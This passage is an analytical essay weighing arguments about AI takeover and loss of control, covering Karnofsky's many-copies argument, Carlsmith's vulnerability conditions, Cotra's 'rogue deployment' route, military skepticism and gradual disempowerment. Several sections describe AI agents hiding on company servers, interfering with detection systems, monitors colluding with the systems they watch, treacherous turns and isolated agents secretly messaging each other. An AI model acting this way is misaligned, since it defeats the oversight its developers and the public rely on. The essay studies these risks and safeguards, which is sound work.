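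The best reply is that capability may grow gradually enough for the lessons to carry over. Kraus complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear why they expect a clean break between AI weak enough to study safely and AI strong enough to be fatal. Without such a break, developers could use each generation to help make the next one safe. People who regard AI as a normal technology also rely on capability growing gradually.

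Gradual growth, however, still involves a critical try, spread over many small steps instead of one large leap. This is an improvement only if each step is much safer than the leap. Suppose a single leap to dangerous capability has a 30 percent chance of ending in disaster. Ten smaller steps with a 1 percent chance each would carry a total risk of just under 10 percent, but at 5 percent each the total would be about 40 percent, higher than for the leap. Developers can lower the risk of each step if they are willing to stop whenever their methods begin to fail.

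Kraus also criticizes the book's story of how a takeover might happen. In it, an AI called Sable escapes from a company that does no real safety testing, in a world with no meaningful AI regulation. Kraus finds this implausible because the years before superintelligence could bring visible disruption, such as job losses and deepfake scams, and public alarm could push governments to act. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks". Kraus thinks this claim is so sweeping that it would take a whole book to assess.

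### Caution among rivals

Even if every developer knew how to be careful, some might feel they couldn't be. Pinker's advice about the Doomsday Computer, "Don't build one," would be enough if a single person were deciding. But as Bengio writes, humanity "is not a single mind but billions of them", divided among companies and countries with their own objectives. He argues that if people could coordinate perfectly, they wouldn't strictly need to solve the alignment problem, because they could avoid every experiment with a real chance of producing uncontrolled AI.

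There are two kinds of race between companies, and they need different remedies. Suppose each of two companies values the outcome at 3 if both are careful, 1 if both race, and 0 if it is careful while its rival races. If racing against a careful rival is worth 2, each company prefers to be careful as long as it can trust the other to be, and reliable inspections may be enough to stop the race. If it is worth 4, each does better by racing whatever the other does, and only penalties that change these values will work. Companies that say they would slow down if everyone did are describing the first kind of race, but it is hard to know whether they mean it until someone offers them an agreement to slow down together.

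The supplement quotes Elon Musk as saying in June 2025 that he had been dragging his feet on AI because he didn't want to "make Terminator real", but then realized that it was happening whether he took part or not. "I'd rather be a participant," he said. MIRI makes a similar point about companies, arguing that a cautious project that halts does nothing to stop an incautious one.

A technology company that takes a gamble keeps much of the gain if it succeeds, while the public bears most of the loss if it fails. Bengio compares this to fossil fuel companies and the climate, and to the drug thalidomide. He adds that when future risks are very uncertain, developers can easily convince themselves that they will find a solution in time. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* objects that technology companies are unlikely to kill all of humanity because doing so is unprofitable.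 They are certainly unlikely to do it on purpose, but a gamble could still lead them to do it by accident.

People can also get used to danger. Yudkowsky and Soares report that bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance of AI going catastrophically wrong for civilization at 10 to 25 percent. The two figures are not directly comparable, because engineers calculate theirs from measurements and Amodei's is a personal judgement, but a builder who had only an estimate like Amodei's for a bridge would not open it.

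The same supplement gives a more instructive example from anaesthesia. For more than two decades, between 1 and 10 in every 10,000 patients died, and anaesthetists considered this good by the standards of medicine. In the 1980s they adopted a simple set of monitoring standards, and the death rate fell by a factor of about one hundred. These careful professionals had studied safety extensively, yet they tolerated about a hundred times as many deaths as necessary until they adopted fixed rules. This is a point in favour of safety planning at any level of AI.

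Competition defeats careful development only if rivalry weakens safety work enough to matter and no outsider is strong enough to restrain the competitors. The best reply is that outsiders often are strong enough. Drug companies now have to satisfy regulators before they sell a medicine, and Kraus notes that AI companies have to comply with laws such as Europe's AI Act. Such rules can restrain companies within one jurisdiction, but they help less between rival states, which have no regulator above them. The argument from competition assumes the least about machines of the four, because rivalry could lead a company to skip safety tests on a system that adjusts drug doses whether or not superintelligence is possible.

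### Lesser AI as the road to superintelligence

Kraus says that Yudkowsky and Soares are not concerned about any existing AI, which matters to them chiefly because it leads to superintelligence. MIRI thinks AI is unlikely to stay for long at the level of the best human scientists, since machines are faster, easier to expand and able to work on their own improvement. Its favourite precedent is Go, in which AI went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best. How well one game can predict the speed of AI progress in general is disputed.

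MIRI's leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 percent if governments do not respond aggressively soon. They therefore want a worldwide halt to progress towards superintelligence until people can make it safe, which they think could take generations. For the near term they propose an "off switch", which would require governments to track the relevant hardware, confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites and decide who can order a shutdown. MIRI notes that this would also help with smaller accidents, such as AI systems that get stuck in loops with one another and slow down the internet. So people who care only about superintelligence may ask for much of the same planning as people who care only about current AI.

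MIRI treats bad behaviour in weaker systems as a warning about superintelligence, but refuses to treat good behaviour in them as reassurance. This seems inconsistent, but it can be reasonable. A student who fails an easy exam will probably fail a hard one, but passing the easy exam is only weak evidence of passing the hard one. The reasoning depends on safety becoming harder as AI improves, however, and some failures of weak systems may come from incompetence that better systems would not have.

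### Aguirre's stopping point

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, accepts much of the critics' case but wants to keep building AI. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that the danger lies in combining autonomy, generality and intelligence. He thinks humanity should refuse to build systems that have all three at or above the level of the most capable people, and should build "Tool AI" instead. The chapter *Engineering the future* gives examples of low-risk tools with only one of the properties. A bidding program for auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and the Go program AlphaGo is highly capable. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and need more careful management. Aguirre accepts that tools can still be dangerous, but he compares them to a chainsaw and systems with all three properties to a pet tiger.

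Aguirre wants guarantees for whatever autonomy tools do have, meaning a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. One possible way to get this is to prove mathematically that a program has a certain property, such as that a human can shut it down. Researchers can do this today for short programs and simple properties, but doing it for a large neural network is a much more ambitious goal.

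To enforce the limit, *How to not build AGI* proposes caps on computation. The caps would start at 10^27 arithmetic operations in total to produce any AI model's output, including the operations used to train it, and 10^20 operations per second when it runs. Only a few companies make the specialized chips, and the chips could include locks that stop a model unless a regulator keeps renewing its licence. Developers of systems with all three properties would be strictly liable for harm, so victims would not have to prove fault. Licences would become harder to obtain as systems became more capable.

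The proposal addresses the arguments from irreversibility and competition by keeping developers away from the critical try and applying the same limit to rivals. It is much less clear whether people could stop there for long. Aguirre admits that the caps will become harder to maintain as chips become cheaper and algorithms improve. If better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, then after five years a developer could do with 10^27 operations what would take 32 times as many today. An appendix to *Keep the Future Human* therefore proposes letting an international agency lower the limit to compensate, or raise it if safety guarantees allowed.

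Computation caps also do little to limit autonomy, because a model that answers questions can also run as an agent once somebody connects it to tools and tells it to keep going. In TWiT's *Beyond Tool AI* in 2025, Aguirre could still describe most AI systems as tools that "sit there until you ask them to do something". By the end of 2026 the leading systems were agents. In well under two years, the industry had moved a long way towards the combination he considers dangerous, without any single step that everyone recognized as crossing a line.

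In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, Aguirre himself identifies the main pressure. He imagines a chief executive and a military commander whose rivals make faster and better decisions with AI. Each has a reason to approve whatever the machine recommends, until the human's job is to click "yes, go ahead". A tool that must wait for a human is at a disadvantage against an agent that doesn't have to, so owners of tools will keep wanting to remove the human.

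Aguirre lists nuclear technologies, space weapons, the bioengineering of humans and eugenics among the areas where societies have imposed limits. These limits show that people can choose not to do something they are able to do. But several countries built nuclear weapons before treaties restricted their spread, and few businesses have depended on eugenics. General autonomous AI promises large profits to many companies, so development would not stop at tool AI on its own. The limit could last only if governments kept enforcing it and adjusting it as technology changed, and if rival states could check that the others were doing the same.

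## The case that human-level machines could dominate by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that machines with roughly human abilities could overpower humanity because there would be so many of them. He made the argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. Many accounts of a machine takeover give the machine abilities that no human has, such as inventing weapons that nobody could foresee, but Karnofsky thinks the danger doesn't depend on them.

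Karnofsky uses "defeat" literally, to mean that AI systems kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He sets aside their motives and supposes that people, "for some weird reason", keep building AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity, then asks whether the AI systems could succeed. He compares this to another planet of highly skilled people, about as numerous as the people on Earth, trying to bring down civilization over the internet. Such a population would be dangerous even if its members were no smarter than people on Earth.

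The argument is therefore about what machines could do, and someone who thinks AI systems will never try to dominate humans can accept all of it. Karnofsky thinks the ability alone is reason to worry, because very few things could end civilization even if they tried.

### Counting the copies

Training an AI system takes an enormous amount of computing, but running one copy of the finished system takes comparatively little. When training ends, the developer's computers are free to run copies. Let C be the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, r the number per second that one running copy takes, and Y the number of seconds in a year, about 3.15 × 10^7. The computing power that went into training could then run this many copies for a year:

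N = C / (r × Y)

Karnofsky sets C at 10^30 and r at 10^14. Dividing C by r gives 10^16 seconds of running time, enough to run about 317 million copies for a year. He puts the world's working-age population at roughly 5 billion, so the copies would amount to about 6 percent of it, within his range of 5 to 10 percent. They would outnumber the active and reserve members of the US armed forces by more than 100 to 1. He expects the number of copies to grow from there, because copies that do skilled work could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one.

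Both inputs were guesses. Karnofsky drew on a report in which the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computing human-level AI might need. His figure for running a copy is about a tenth of the report's central estimate. Substituting that estimate and changing nothing else lowers his result to 32 million. His figure for training is about ten times Cotra's projection of what would be available in 2036, the year he assumed for the first human-level AI. He notes that using the report's central estimates for both would give an even larger population, because its central estimate for training is much higher than his.

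Counterintuitively, the formula implies that the less computation human-level AI takes to train, the fewer copies the training computers can run. Aguirre's proposed cap on computation starts at 10^27 operations. If that were enough to train a human-level system, and a copy still took 10^14 operations per second to run, the same amount of computation would run only about 317,000 copies for a year, a thousandth of Karnofsky's figure.

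But a developer can use computers other than the ones it trained on, so the world's whole stock of AI hardware is a better guide to how many machines there could eventually be. In *Economic impact of AI*, the research group Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents running the leading models at once, or billions running efficient open models. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, explain that the estimate starts from high-bandwidth memory because its supply limits how many AI chips anyone can build. They warn that slow data centre construction could delay the use of this hardware.

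So three years of the world's chip production could run fewer agents on leading models than Karnofsky expected from a single training run. These agents would equal between 0.7 and 3.4 percent of the working-age population. That comparison understates their labour, though, because hardware can run day and night. If an agent works all 8,760 hours of the year and a person works 2,000, the agents would work as many hours as 145 to 750 million people. The same adjustment would raise the figure for Karnofsky's copies by the same factor.

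These agents are also not human-level. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) estimated that OpenAI alone had enough computing power for tens of millions of digital workers, but only on a narrow set of tasks. An agent that does half of a person's job very fast may still lack the skills a conspiracy would need, such as hiding, planning and recruiting allies.

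Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, and Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. There is still no settled way to predict how large the first population of human-level machines will be. *Counting AGIs* tries five methods, including one that starts from the human brain and another that starts from the capabilities of chips. Karnofsky's figure is best read as showing that a population of hundreds of millions is possible, which the hardware estimates support, rather than as a forecast.

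### Bodies, servers and allies

Copies of an AI system would be limited by having no bodies and by running in buildings that people own. Karnofsky answers that AI systems could operate robots and military equipment remotely, earn money through research or financial trading, and use that money to get people to act for them. They might also get people's help through deception, threats or honest offers, and could promise their allies better treatment after winning.

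This is a good answer to the claim that software can't affect the physical world, since many people already affect it from a desk. It is a weaker account of how machines would get rich. Banks and governments can freeze accounts. A trader's profits also usually come at the expense of other traders, so a hundred million copies could not each earn what the first one earned.

Switching off the servers is a more serious obstacle. Karnofsky expects hostile machines to avoid it through a collective version of Bostrom's treacherous turn, while people keep creating more copies and giving them more responsibility because it is profitable. In the meantime, the machines would need what he calls an "AI headquarters", property where they could run servers and build equipment without interference. A human ally might buy the site for them, or they might exploit security holes in a company's servers and fake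 the evidence of ordinary work. He thinks people might hesitate to attack a headquarters that had enough weapons, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

People might instead keep human-level AI rare. Karnofsky thinks that could be even more dangerous, because the world would be full of computers with few AI systems competing for them. He uses the researcher Carl Shulman's image of "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One system that broke into enough servers could copy itself, recruit a few people and rent more machines, and it would look to outsiders like an ordinary trading business.

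The argument finds danger both in having many AI systems and in having few, which is reason for some suspicion, but the two dangers depend on different facts. Many systems are dangerous only if people hand them a great deal of responsibility, and a few are dangerous only if computer security is weak. Better security would reduce both dangers, so precautions can still help.

Another common reply is that many companies and governments will have AI, and their systems will hold one another in check. Karnofsky grants that this is a reasonable response to many stories about new military technology. He thinks it fails if AI systems in general have different goals from humans and are willing to cooperate with each other, because the outcome then depends on the total strength of the machines against that of the people. That is true, but it assumes cooperation, which is the hardest part. Systems built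 by rival companies would have to discover a common interest, trust each other to keep a bargain and communicate without getting caught.

Karnofsky suggests that human-level machines might email one another. Emails leave records, and any method that lets one machine verify another's intentions might let human overseers verify them too. Still, keeping machines from communicating can be difficult. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages.

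Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that they would be enough. He compares AI systems to people in revolutions and civil wars, who can start fighting very quickly once they see that others will join them. The comparison is fair but limited, because AI developers have tools that a government facing a revolt lacks. They can restore a system to an earlier state, read its working notes and run it through a thousand staged opportunities to rebel, at least if it has not learned to defeat these methods.

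### Finding work for the newcomers

Karnofsky's machines become powerful partly by being useful, so they need an economy that can use them. An economy probably couldn't absorb several hundred million new workers in a year. A firm that suddenly gained a million staff would have to decide what each should do, who should check their work and how to keep them from undoing what others had done. Managers can most easily direct very large groups when everyone does much the same thing, such as watching camera feeds. Research, law and finance are much harder to organize on that scale.

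Ideas also have to become products before they earn much. Pinker's point about the year-long drug trial applies to a whole economy. A company with a revolutionary workforce could expect its competitors to lobby hard for rules that slow it down.

There are partial answers. AI systems could manage other AI systems, scientific research divides fairly well into separate projects, and companies would probably have spent years learning to use weaker agents first. Companies also don't seem short of uses for AI at present. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than supply. But buying more AI output is easier than reorganizing a business around it, so this is only modest evidence that companies would find work for hundreds of millions of human-level AI workers.

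The difficulty would slow the scenario more than prevent it. If absorption took ten years, machines could still come to rival the human workforce, but people would have those ten years to notice trouble and tighten their controls. The first deployments may also not depend on commercial demand. A government that feared a rival's AI might put the first human-level systems to work on weapons, in fortified sites with their own power supply and a small, secretive staff. Such sites would closely resemble the headquarters that Karnofsky describes for the machines.

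### One machine or many

Carlsmith's term "vulnerability condition" covers both the classic picture of a single machine with a decisive strategic advantage and Karnofsky's picture of a vast workforce. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith treats the single all-powerful machine as an extreme case of a much wider class. The term includes cases where safety depends on active limits, so people are still in a vulnerability condition when the limits are working. For example, a laboratory whose AI could escape if the monitoring failed is vulnerable even while the monitoring works.

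Carlsmith distinguishes local from global vulnerability by how bad a failure could get. Suppose that, without close monitoring of its reasoning, an AI could manipulate its training to stop developers from changing its values, but could not escape or help other systems take over. The developers are then locally vulnerable. If the AI could also break out of an insecure environment and would then have a real chance of taking over the world, the vulnerability is global, and a failure might be permanent.

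A superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage makes people vulnerable to a single AI. If one company's model could succeed only with help from another company's, people are vulnerable to multiple AIs but not to either alone. Carlsmith counts every running copy as a separate AI, so Karnofsky's 300 million copies are multiple AIs even if they are identical. Copies probably have similar aims, but each might want power for itself, like clones of a very selfish person.

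Multiple AIs can also seek power with or without coordination. For example, if a company uses one AI to monitor another, the two are coordinating when the monitor approves an action that it recognizes as a grab for power. They may do this without exchanging messages if each can predict what the other will do. In an uncoordinated case, one company's model goes rogue, people turn to a second company's model for help, and the second model independently goes rogue too.

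In these terms, Karnofsky's scenario is a global vulnerability to coordinated power-seeking by multiple AIs. Carlsmith points out that this requires all the relevant systems to have bad aims at once, to be able to coordinate, and to expect to gain from coordinating even after dividing the winnings. They must also prefer that bargain to one that includes some humans. An uncoordinated takeover requires no bargain, but the systems must go rogue within a fairly short time of one another, because long gaps would let people deal with each failure before the next.

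Despite these extra requirements, Carlsmith thinks vulnerability to several AIs will be harder to avoid than vulnerability to one. His hope of restraining a single superintelligence depends on other powerful AI systems, which would improve computer security, watch for suspicious behaviour and test the controls. People who rely on those systems are vulnerable to them, and so need a reason to trust them.

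Like the shopkeeper, AI developers have other options. Carlsmith suggests that AI without long-term aims could do much of the checking, since looking for a back door in a piece of code is a short task. People, and ordinary software that people can verify, could provide some of the protection. He still expects the default path to superintelligent agents to lead to a global vulnerability condition of some kind. Disaster need not follow, since whether machines in that position would seek power depends on their incentives, including what they stand to lose by failing.

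### From the company to the state

Cotra, whose report supplied Karnofsky's figures, has since described a more specific route to power. It begins with a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on an AI company's own computers without its knowledge. They interfere with the systems that should detect them and draw in newer, more capable models as the company trains them. Meanwhile, the company hands more of its work to AI. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, quotes her conclusion that the group could gain control of the company's operation and the development of future AI systems. It could then "seize hard power" if governments and armed forces had come to depend on those systems.

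In August 2026, after helping to investigate the Hugging Face incident, Cotra wrote that the leading agents would probably be able to establish a rogue deployment within six months. That forecast covers only the first step toward a takeover, though people have sometimes read it as predicting the takeover itself.

Her route removes two difficulties in Karnofsky's scenario. The agents need no secret headquarters, because the company keeps supplying them with computers and electricity. They also don't have to wait until the whole economy uses them, since AI companies already rely heavily on agents to write code and do research. But they survive only if they stay hidden from people who know more about AI than almost anyone else and can inspect every machine in the building.

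In the last step, from company to state, governments would become so dependent on AI because they need it to counter AI used by others. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, compares this to police needing cars to catch criminals in cars. If AI can find software flaws faster than people can, developers need AI to fix them in time. If AI-controlled drones can hunt people down, governments may need drones and AI surveillance to stop them. She expects every country's armed forces to eventually depend entirely on AI for protection against other countries' AI. This could happen even if every government is careful, because each step toward dependence may be safer than falling behind.

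She adds that companies are likely to train all these systems in broadly similar ways, so several might have the same faults. American and Chinese military systems might then cooperate to disempower both governments, even if their goals differed. This is an example of the coordinated power-seeking that Carlsmith describes, and the argument has the same gap, because an American system with its own aim might get a better deal from Washington than from its Chinese counterpart.

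Cotra also considers a company whose AI does exactly what it should. Rapid improvement could turn a lead of a few months into a much larger lead in ability, until only the company's own AI could defend against it. The company's leaders might then gain the power of a state. Torges (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, puts the chance of a takeover led by an AI company's leader alone at about 8 percent, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that people have solved the alignment problem. This estimate mixes gut feeling with a simple model. He doesn't put it higher because a company has to get past its own government, which can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. A hidden group of agents would be harder to see, but once discovered, it would face the same government and its army.

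### Guarded, crewed and offline

Jake Steckler doubts that machines could take that army away. As a company commander in the US military, he was responsible for roughly $400 million of equipment, including attack helicopters, reconnaissance drones, vehicles and small arms. He says a swarm of agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Soldiers guard and operate the equipment, and most of it is not connected to the internet.

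That bears on a warning Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave in September 2026. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Amodei said AI could potentially take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months. Such a takeover would be a catastrophe for banks, hospitals and almost everyone else, but if Steckler is right, it would still leave humans in control of tanks and warships.

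Steckler sees three ways AI might overcome this. It could seize existing weapons, build its own, or get armed forces not to fight by threatening leaders or controlling something as dangerous as the American nuclear arsenal. He thinks the armed forces would have to replace much of what they own before AI could seize their weapons. Most of the drones the military now calls "AI-enabled" have human pilots and use narrow AI instead of the leading general-purpose models. Somebody also has to switch on a small drone or load a large one onto its catapult.

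Replacement is slow even when the new technology is available and plainly better. The US military has over 2 million troops and about 750 bases abroad, and many competing interests inside it resist change. Some cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete. Until 2019, the American system for commanding nuclear forces still relied on 8-inch floppy disks, which date from the 1970s.

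Steckler argues that a takeover would require many unlikely things to happen, and that the world would have time to become alert to the danger while they did, though he does not call any single obstacle insurmountable. This is a sound reason to distrust a story that sounds convincing one step at a time, but it is weaker if the steps are connected. For example, a government that was losing a war might remove several safeguards in the same month. His three routes are also alternatives, so blocking one would not block the others.

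History also supports Steckler less than it first appears to. Armies kept their horses for decades partly because they were at peace for much of that time, and those that fought in the Second World War changed rapidly. Some forces are already moving in the direction Cotra expects. Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), which interviews Robert Sparrow, describes militaries as increasingly using AI to direct weapons with minimal human oversight. A force can start using AI to help choose targets long before it replaces its aircraft.

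Crews and fences also don't protect the information soldiers act on. Johnstone (2026), in *The Real Danger Of AI*, relays a CNN report from that September about an AI-assisted intelligence report that falsely claimed a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. American aircraft were reportedly already in the air, preparing to attack the ship, when human intelligence officers found the error. One description of the episode was that it "almost started a war". The episode shows that software can influence crewed weapons through the people who operate them, although no machine seized a weapon and nothing suggests that the AI was pursuing an aim of its own. It also supports Steckler, because a separate human check stopped the attack.

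The episode wouldn't surprise Steckler, who considers poorly controlled AI in military settings a clear and large-scale threat, though well short of a takeover. He wants safety advocates to concentrate on it, partly because many of the remedies would also reduce the more speculative danger of a takeover, and partly because officials are likely to dismiss stories of robot coups. He and Cotra could support some of the same rules for military AI even though they disagree completely about how the future will go.

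### What would decide between them

Much of the disagreement is about timing. Steckler describes the armed forces as they are and expects them to change slowly, while Cotra describes what they might become after years of competition. Slow replacement would delay the last step of her route but not block it, since a group of agents that could stay hidden inside a company might wait. How long the group could go unnoticed therefore matters as much as how fast armies buy drones. A company could test this by having trusted staff hide agents on its own network and timing how long its monitors take to find them.

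The military risk depends much less on the total number of AI systems than on how many weapons can move and fire without a person's cooperation, whether they run on general-purpose models from the same few companies, and whether crews can still override them. Steckler's objection holds if most weapons keep their crews and their narrow software, but it is much weaker if armed forces come to rely on a couple of companies' models for targeting, supply and communications all at once, even if every helicopter still has a pilot. Governments can test their dependence by running exercises in which units must fight with their AI systems switched off.

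Machines might also build an arsenal of their own, depending on how fast they could turn intelligence into factories. Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, objects that people who expect extinction treat the physical world like a chessboard, on which the cleverer player always wins. He thinks that moving enough material to build a machine civilization would take a long time, and that nobody could prepare a worldwide attack without being detected. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario Kaveh criticizes, agrees that physical infrastructure would be the main bottleneck. But in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he forecast that competition between the United States and China would drive a rapid transformation of the economy to overcome it. Evidence about which prediction is more accurate should appear well before any takeover. If robots begin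 to build factories and more robots much faster than people can, with little human help, Kokotajlo's forecast becomes more credible. If new factories still take years and need thousands of human workers, even a very large population of human-level machines would depend on people for hardware, which people could withhold.

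## The case that people could lose control without any machine seizing it

Machines might come to dominate without hostile aims or the skill to hide them, although Karnofsky and Cotra describe takeovers that require both. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose influence over their own societies because AI becomes a cheaper and better alternative to them in almost every role. No AI has to plan this, and people may have a good reason for each step.

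### Why institutions serve people

Institutions serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions can't run without people. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason matters more and is easy to overlook because it has held in every society so far.

A café sells coffee to people because they have money, and most people have money because somebody pays them to work. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy, and workers have received about 60 percent of national income for over a century. If AI does the work for less, that money stops flowing to workers. They have less to spend, so companies gain less by serving them. A company that insists on human decisions loses business to rivals that don't. Young people stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes it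 easier for AI to replace them.

In the milder outcome, people live well on investments or state payments while a growing share of the economy serves AI systems. In the severe one, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities. The severe outcome requires much more to go wrong, because governments would also have to fail to redistribute the new wealth.

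Governments depend on people for taxes, labour and obedience. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the need for educated workers and willing soldiers gave rulers a reason to build schools and extend political rights. They compare a state funded by taxes on AI companies to "rentier states", which are funded by oil or similar income and have less need to listen to their citizens. Officials and police officers can also refuse an order, but a government that has automated their jobs no longer faces that risk. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean.

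Culture also depends on people, because ideas have always needed human minds to spread. An idea that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, but AI systems that write, recommend and learn from each other's output could keep spreading it. Kulveit and colleagues point to "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' AI. This is the most speculative part of the argument. Sydney did little harm, and it spread because people found it fascinating.

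One institution may fail to correct another. A government could keep people fed by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, but people would then depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on them for revenue. Companies that profit from replacing workers could also spend some of those profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades.

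### Measurable goals and accumulating damage

Paul Christiano had already described a related process in *What failure looks like* (2019). He starts from the fact that trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure over a short time. A police force can quickly learn which methods reduce reported crime, but it is much harder to learn which prevent crime. AI widens this gap by trying far more methods than people could. A force that aims to make citizens report feeling safe may hide its failures and suppress complaints.

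Clicks on Facebook, which Russell and LeCun argued about, were a measurable goal of this kind, and people did replace them. Christiano expects such fixes to work for a while. Eventually, he thinks, the systems will become so complex that people need AI to make the fixes too, and that AI will also pursue something easy to measure. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really are getting richer. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". He also describes a "bang", in which AI systems that behaved well to gain influence all stop behaving well when society can't recover, but the whimper doesn't require such systems.

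Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes "decisive" risk, in which one abrupt event ruins humanity, from "accumulative" risk, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. She compares accumulative risk to climate change, in which emissions that each seem minor add up to a major problem. In her example, set in 2040, AI has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, while fake content, hacked household devices and mass surveillance have destroyed much of people's trust in each other and in government.

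Her scenario ends in collapse, whereas Kulveit and colleagues' could end in a rich and orderly society where people no longer have much influence. Backup power stations and emergency food stores would help against a collapse, but they would not restore that influence.

### A ministry hands over its decisions

Imagine a ministry whose 2,000 officers decide 500,000 disability claims a year, or 250 each. It hands the work to AI in four stages:

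1. The AI drafts each decision and an officer approves it. All 2,000 officers stay.
2. The AI decides simple claims alone. The ministry keeps 800 officers for the rest.
3. The AI decides every claim and officers hear only appeals. The ministry keeps 200.
4. The AI hears appeals and proposes changes to the rules. Twenty officers remain to sign them off.

Every stage saves money and shortens the queue. Then a new minister wants people to make the decisions again. Suppose an experienced officer can train three recruits in two years, so the number of trained officers can at most quadruple in that time. With 800 officers, the ministry could get back to 2,000 within two years. It would need four years with 200 officers and eight with 20.

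If the country can tolerate two years of disruption, the ministry needs to keep at least 500 officers. It falls below that number between the second and third stages, without anyone noticing anything unusual. The minister still has the legal power to switch the AI off, but 200 officers could decide only 50,000 claims in the first year, leaving 450,000 undecided. Sienicki and Sienicki regard whether people could tolerate stopping the system as the real test of whether they control it, since an organization can keep its formal authority long after stopping the system has become too disruptive.

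Officers may lose control in a weaker sense as early as the first stage, because their approval is not much of a safeguard if they can't see the AI's errors. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomized trial in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help while researchers lowered its reliability in steps from 90 percent to zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 to 58 percent, and only 12.5 percent of them volunteered that the AI had got worse. Asking some of them to form their own view first did not help. The trial tested a single skill in a laboratory, and 38 percent of the participants were still in training, so real officers might do better.

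Practice matters as well. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI agents wears away the very skills people need to oversee them. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, cite a study of 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. After 12 weeks of working with AI, their rate of finding precancerous growths without it was 21 percent lower than before. Park and colleagues model the process like this:

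dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

In Park and colleagues' model, H is human skill on a scale from 0 to 1, and D is the share of work that people delegate to AI. α sets how fast people learn by practising, β sets how fast they forget, and ε, which is 0.01, allows for learning from scratch. Switching off the AI makes D zero, so skill then grows at a rate of α(H + ε)(1 − H). That rate is about 0.255α for people who have kept half their skill, but only 0.02α for people who have kept 1 percent, which is roughly 13 times slower. In their simulations, making people do 20 percent of tasks without AI preserved 92 percent more skill than the baseline. These numbers are tentative because the forgetting rate for each profession was set from a single measurement, and any curve of this kind could be made to fit one measurement.

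Correcting past decisions requires evidence as well as skill. *The Reversal Gap* (Zinner, 2026) describes how vote-counting software in Humboldt County, California, deleted 197 ballots from the official result in 2008. Volunteers found the error because the county had kept the paper ballots, and they spent 65 hours scanning all 60,000 of them. If the ministry had kept the AI's decisions but not the medical records, even 2,000 trained officers could not work out whom the AI had wrongly refused.

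In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano gave two reasons why society might be unable to reverse delegation to AI on a vast scale. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems would be powerful enough to stop them. Only the first reason applies to the ministry, so the minister would be unable to take the work back even if the AI were perfectly obedient.

### Why testing each system would miss the harm

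Suppose the ministry checks the AI against 10,000 old claims before each stage and finds every time that it makes fewer mistakes than the officers. The tests are sound, but they don't show the harm, which is that the ministry can no longer work without the AI. The company that built the AI is even less likely to notice, because the ministry is the one dismissing the officers.

Kulveit and colleagues make the same point about whole societies, which can drift away from what people want even while every AI system meets its specification. Safety engineers know similar cases from other industries. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a method that looks for the causes of accidents in how the parts of an organization interact, because a system can become dangerous even when every part does what it should. The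 paper distinguishes active loss of control, in which an AI undermines the people in charge, from the passive kind, in which people stop overseeing it meaningfully. Tests for deception or power-seeking are aimed at the active kind.

Even a ministry that rehearsed its own recovery could be too confident. It might plan to borrow staff from the tax office or hire them from insurance companies, which would work if only the ministry had automated. If the tax office and the insurers had also dismissed their experts, there would be nobody to borrow or hire.

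### Could people take control back?

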